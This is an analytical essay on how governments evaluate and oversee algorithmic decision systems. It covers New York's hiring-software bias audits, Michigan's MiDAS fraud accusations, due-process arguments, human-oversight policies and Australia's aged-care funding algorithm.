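The body that publishes performance figures often controls how it calculates them, which can make it harder for outsiders to judge a system from public reports. Engstrom and Ho give the example of Sunnyvale, California, which President Clinton praised in 1993 as a model for government. The city tracked thousands of measures, set targets for each department and linked pay to performance. When its overall performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help, it abandoned the index.

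New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, prescribes how auditors calculate bias in software that screens candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

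The main metric is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the group selected most often.

For example, if the software puts forward 180 of 600 men (30%) and 96 of 400 women (24%), the impact ratio for women is 0.24 / 0.30, or 0.8. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose ratio is 0.4 can publish it and keep using the software, although a rejected candidate might use the ratio as evidence under other laws.

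If the software gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. This can hide a large disparity among the highest scorers. If there are 500 men and 500 women, and half of each group scores above the median, the published ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 45 of them are men, it interviews 9% of the men and 1% of the women. The ratio for the interviews is 0.11, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it.

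The impact ratio also does not measure whether the software picks good candidates. Software that chose people at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group. The ratio can also rise because the most favoured group does worse, even if the others do no better.

Few employers appear to have published anything. In 2024, a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University reported that 155 student investigators had checked 391 employers and found audit results from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

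The law covers software only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight, which nobody outside the company can easily check.

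The city's enforcement did little to change this. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department relied on complaints to find breaches, but candidates are unlikely to complain about software they don't know about. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's help line about hiring software never reached the right department. Fines start at no more than $500, so an employer with an unflattering ratio may risk a fine rather than publish the ratio.

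### Michigan's fraud accusations

If nobody tests a system properly before it is used, a court may be the first to examine it seriously. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. Ho and colleagues report that it accused nearly 40,000 people, with an error rate of 93%. The state demanded repayment with penalties and could take the money from people's wages and tax refunds. Project reports had warned that MiDAS couldn't read large parts of the records transferred from the old system.

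The 93% comes from an early review of about 22,000 cases. A later, larger review, which Robert Charette described in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in 2018, found that 85% of the 40,195 accusations the system had made without human involvement were wrong. Either figure is disastrous, and the agency could have discovered the problem with little work by re-examining a random 100 accusations in the first few weeks. That sample would have been enough to estimate an 85% error rate to within about seven percentage points.

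Claimants sued in federal and state courts. In the federal case, judges let them proceed with the claim that the state had denied them due process, the constitutional right to fair procedures before the government takes something from a person. But the judges did not let them sue as a group because their circumstances varied too much, and only four claimants remained. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the officials in charge were immune because they had not broken clearly established law, since these four had received notices and could have appealed before they lost any money.

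The state case went better for the claimants. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages if the agency's automated decisions violated the state constitution, and Michigan then agreed to pay $20 million to end the case. Ho and colleagues cite that ruling for a broader claim, that the state's court of appeals found that the agency's untested automated decisions did violate the constitution.

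Ho and colleagues criticize the courts, especially the federal ones, for spending much of their effort on the wording of the notices and little on how the agency had designed and supervised the system. Engstrom and Ho also find existing administrative law poorly suited to reviewing algorithms, which is partly why they proposed the random hold-out.

A judge can order an agency to measure its performance. Missouri's food assistance office had so few staff that applicants couldn't get the required interviews, and it then denied them for not having been interviewed. A federal judge ordered the office to report its average call waiting time and the share of denials that resulted from missed interviews. These metrics are sensible, but they are now also targets. A phone system that disconnects callers whenever the queue is full would lower the reported average wait.

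### Does due process require evaluation?

Ho and colleagues argue that agencies already have a legal duty to evaluate AI systems that affect people's benefits, though no statute explicitly requires it. They rely mainly on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 US Supreme Court decision that requires courts to weigh three things when deciding how much protection a person is owed: what the person stands to lose, the risk that the procedure will wrongly take it away (and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk), and the cost to the government.

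The second of these is an error rate, which an agency doesn't know if it has never evaluated its system. Suppose a tool stops 10,000 people's benefits a year, and it would cost $100 to have an official check each case first. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, perfect checks would prevent 200 mistakes for $1 million, or $5,000 each. If it is wrong 20% of the time, each mistake prevented would cost $500. A court might reasonably require the checks at the higher error rate but not at the lower one, and it can't tell which rate applies without an evaluation.

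They also argue from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets American courts overturn "arbitrary and capricious" decisions by federal agencies. An agency has to consider the important aspects of a problem and connect its choice to the evidence. It probably can't do that for a tool whose accuracy it has never measured.

The argument is persuasive as an account of what the law ought to require, but weaker as a prediction of what judges will do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that none of these laws contains an explicit, binding duty to evaluate a tool, let alone compare it with a human baseline, and that courts are reluctant to order studies. They also want evaluations to cover things judges tend to overlook, such as whether claimants understand their rights and feel that staff treated them with dignity.

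### The burden on new tools

Ho and colleagues take seriously the objection that an agency shouldn't have to evaluate a new tool when nobody evaluates the people it would replace. In 2023, American states handled nearly half of their refusals of food assistance improperly or without adequate notice. When researchers made about 2,000 calls to government offices in 2021, fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a person. Missouri's case shows that an understaffed office can violate due process without any algorithm. If only new tools have to pass expensive tests, agencies have a reason to keep a bad service as it is.

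One proposal is to make the tests proportionate and continue them after launch. Software that turns paper forms into text may need only a standard accuracy test and occasional spot checks. A chatbot that advises people on eligibility needs realistic trial conversations, and a system that decides claims by itself may need a randomised trial and permanent monitoring. Small pilots with a reliable fallback should be exempt from the full requirements.

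They criticise an earlier Biden administration memorandum for putting too much of the work before launch. A chatbot that does well in a laboratory can do badly with real claimants, and a tool that looks worrying before launch may prove fairer than overworked staff.

This lightens the burden but doesn't equalise it, because an agency that never modernises still doesn't have to measure anything. Ho and colleagues consider requiring regular evaluation of every important benefits process, human or automated, but note that this would cost agencies even more. The extra cost could be modest if the requirement were simple. A yearly review of 400 randomly chosen staff decisions would measure an error rate of about 10% to within three percentage points, and the agency would already have a baseline when a supplier offered it an automated system.

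### A person in the loop

Many governments rely on a different safeguard and have a person approve each decision. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for this. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes on its own. The best-known of these, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing".

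Green argues that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. Requiring their approval therefore makes a faulty system look acceptable without fixing it. He adds that when something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who clicked "approve".

Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how this might happen. A Google system would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a decision, reportedly cutting the time per decision from several hours to five minutes. State officials stress that a person reviews every recommendation, but a referee with five minutes and a backlog can do little more than read it and agree. A former deputy director at the US Department of Labor called the prospect "a little bit concerning".

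The evidence from earlier sections is more mixed than Green's argument implies. The Wisconsin judge made about as many errors with the risk score as without it, but Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI. In Michigan, the later review found that 85% of the fully automated fraud accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part. The two groups may have differed in other ways. Even if human involvement did lower the error rate, nearly 10,000 of the accusations involving a person were still false.

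Green wants agencies to publish a written justification for each high-stakes algorithm, with evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved it. Requiring evidence seems right, and a parallel test could provide it by comparing the tool alone with the tool plus a reviewer. Requiring public approval for every system is harder to defend, because it could become the kind of slow pre-launch process that Ho and colleagues think keeps bad services in place.

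The NSW Ombudsman's advice sets out conditions for judging whether a person is really involved in a decision. The official may need enough time, the original information, an understanding of how the system works, and both the authority and the practical ability to reject its output.

### Australia's aged-care algorithm

In Australia, a dispute broke out over an aged care system whose trained assessors can't change its results. An assessor examines an older person who needs help at home and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to *aged care single assessment system*, a page from the national audit office (ANAO), an algorithm with fixed rules then assigns the person a funding level. A separate algorithm determines how urgently they need support. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard that on 1 November 2025 assessors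 lost the power to override these results.

The government says the old process was worse. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said some people had waited ten months just for an assessment. The department argues that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. This is a reasonable case for an algorithm, since two assessors may well judge the same person differently. But consistency is only part of the goal, since a tool that underestimated everyone's needs by the same amount would also be consistent.

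The two sides also disagree about whether anyone tested the tool. Aged Care Guide reports evidence from a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. The department points to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. Testing the questions doesn't show whether the final funding level is right. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

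Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that errors accumulate because the tool combines 11 separate assessments. If each were right 95% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. But many of those errors might not change anyone's funding level, so the calculation doesn't show how often the tool gets that level wrong. The article's more serious complaint is that no study has examined how well such combined assessments predict the services people go on to need.

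In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had not properly explained how answers led to results, and had failed to carry out two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier scheme that unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. The first was to publish the rules and algorithms and give people a clear way to seek a review, and the second was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. The department had published information about the funding algorithm three weeks before the report, but the Ombudsman said it was unclear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce the results.

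The Ombudsman did not test whether the funding levels were clinically correct or estimate how many people received the wrong one. The finding is therefore strong evidence of poor administration but provides little evidence about accuracy.

The Ombudsman recommended letting officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Egan (2026) reports in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that a bill to restore the override had already passed the Senate by July, with only the governing Labor party opposed. Yesil (2026) reports in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* that a Senate committee called for immediate legislation in late November. The government prefers a narrower route for exceptional cases, which it expects to open in January 2027. It is spending $18.1 million to review and refine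 the algorithm, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*, and expects to publish an independent review in the first half of 2027.

Green's critique applies to the proposed override as well as to the tool. An override helps only if assessors change more wrong results than right ones. If the tool gets 100 of 1,000 people wrong, and assessors correct 50 of those mistakes but spoil 30 right results, the number of errors falls to 80. If they correct 30 and spoil 50, it rises to 120. Assessors have met the person, so they have a better chance of correcting the tool than an official who sees only a screen. The independent review could measure the override's effect by letting a random half of assessors use it and having a blind panel judge a sample of cases from both halves.
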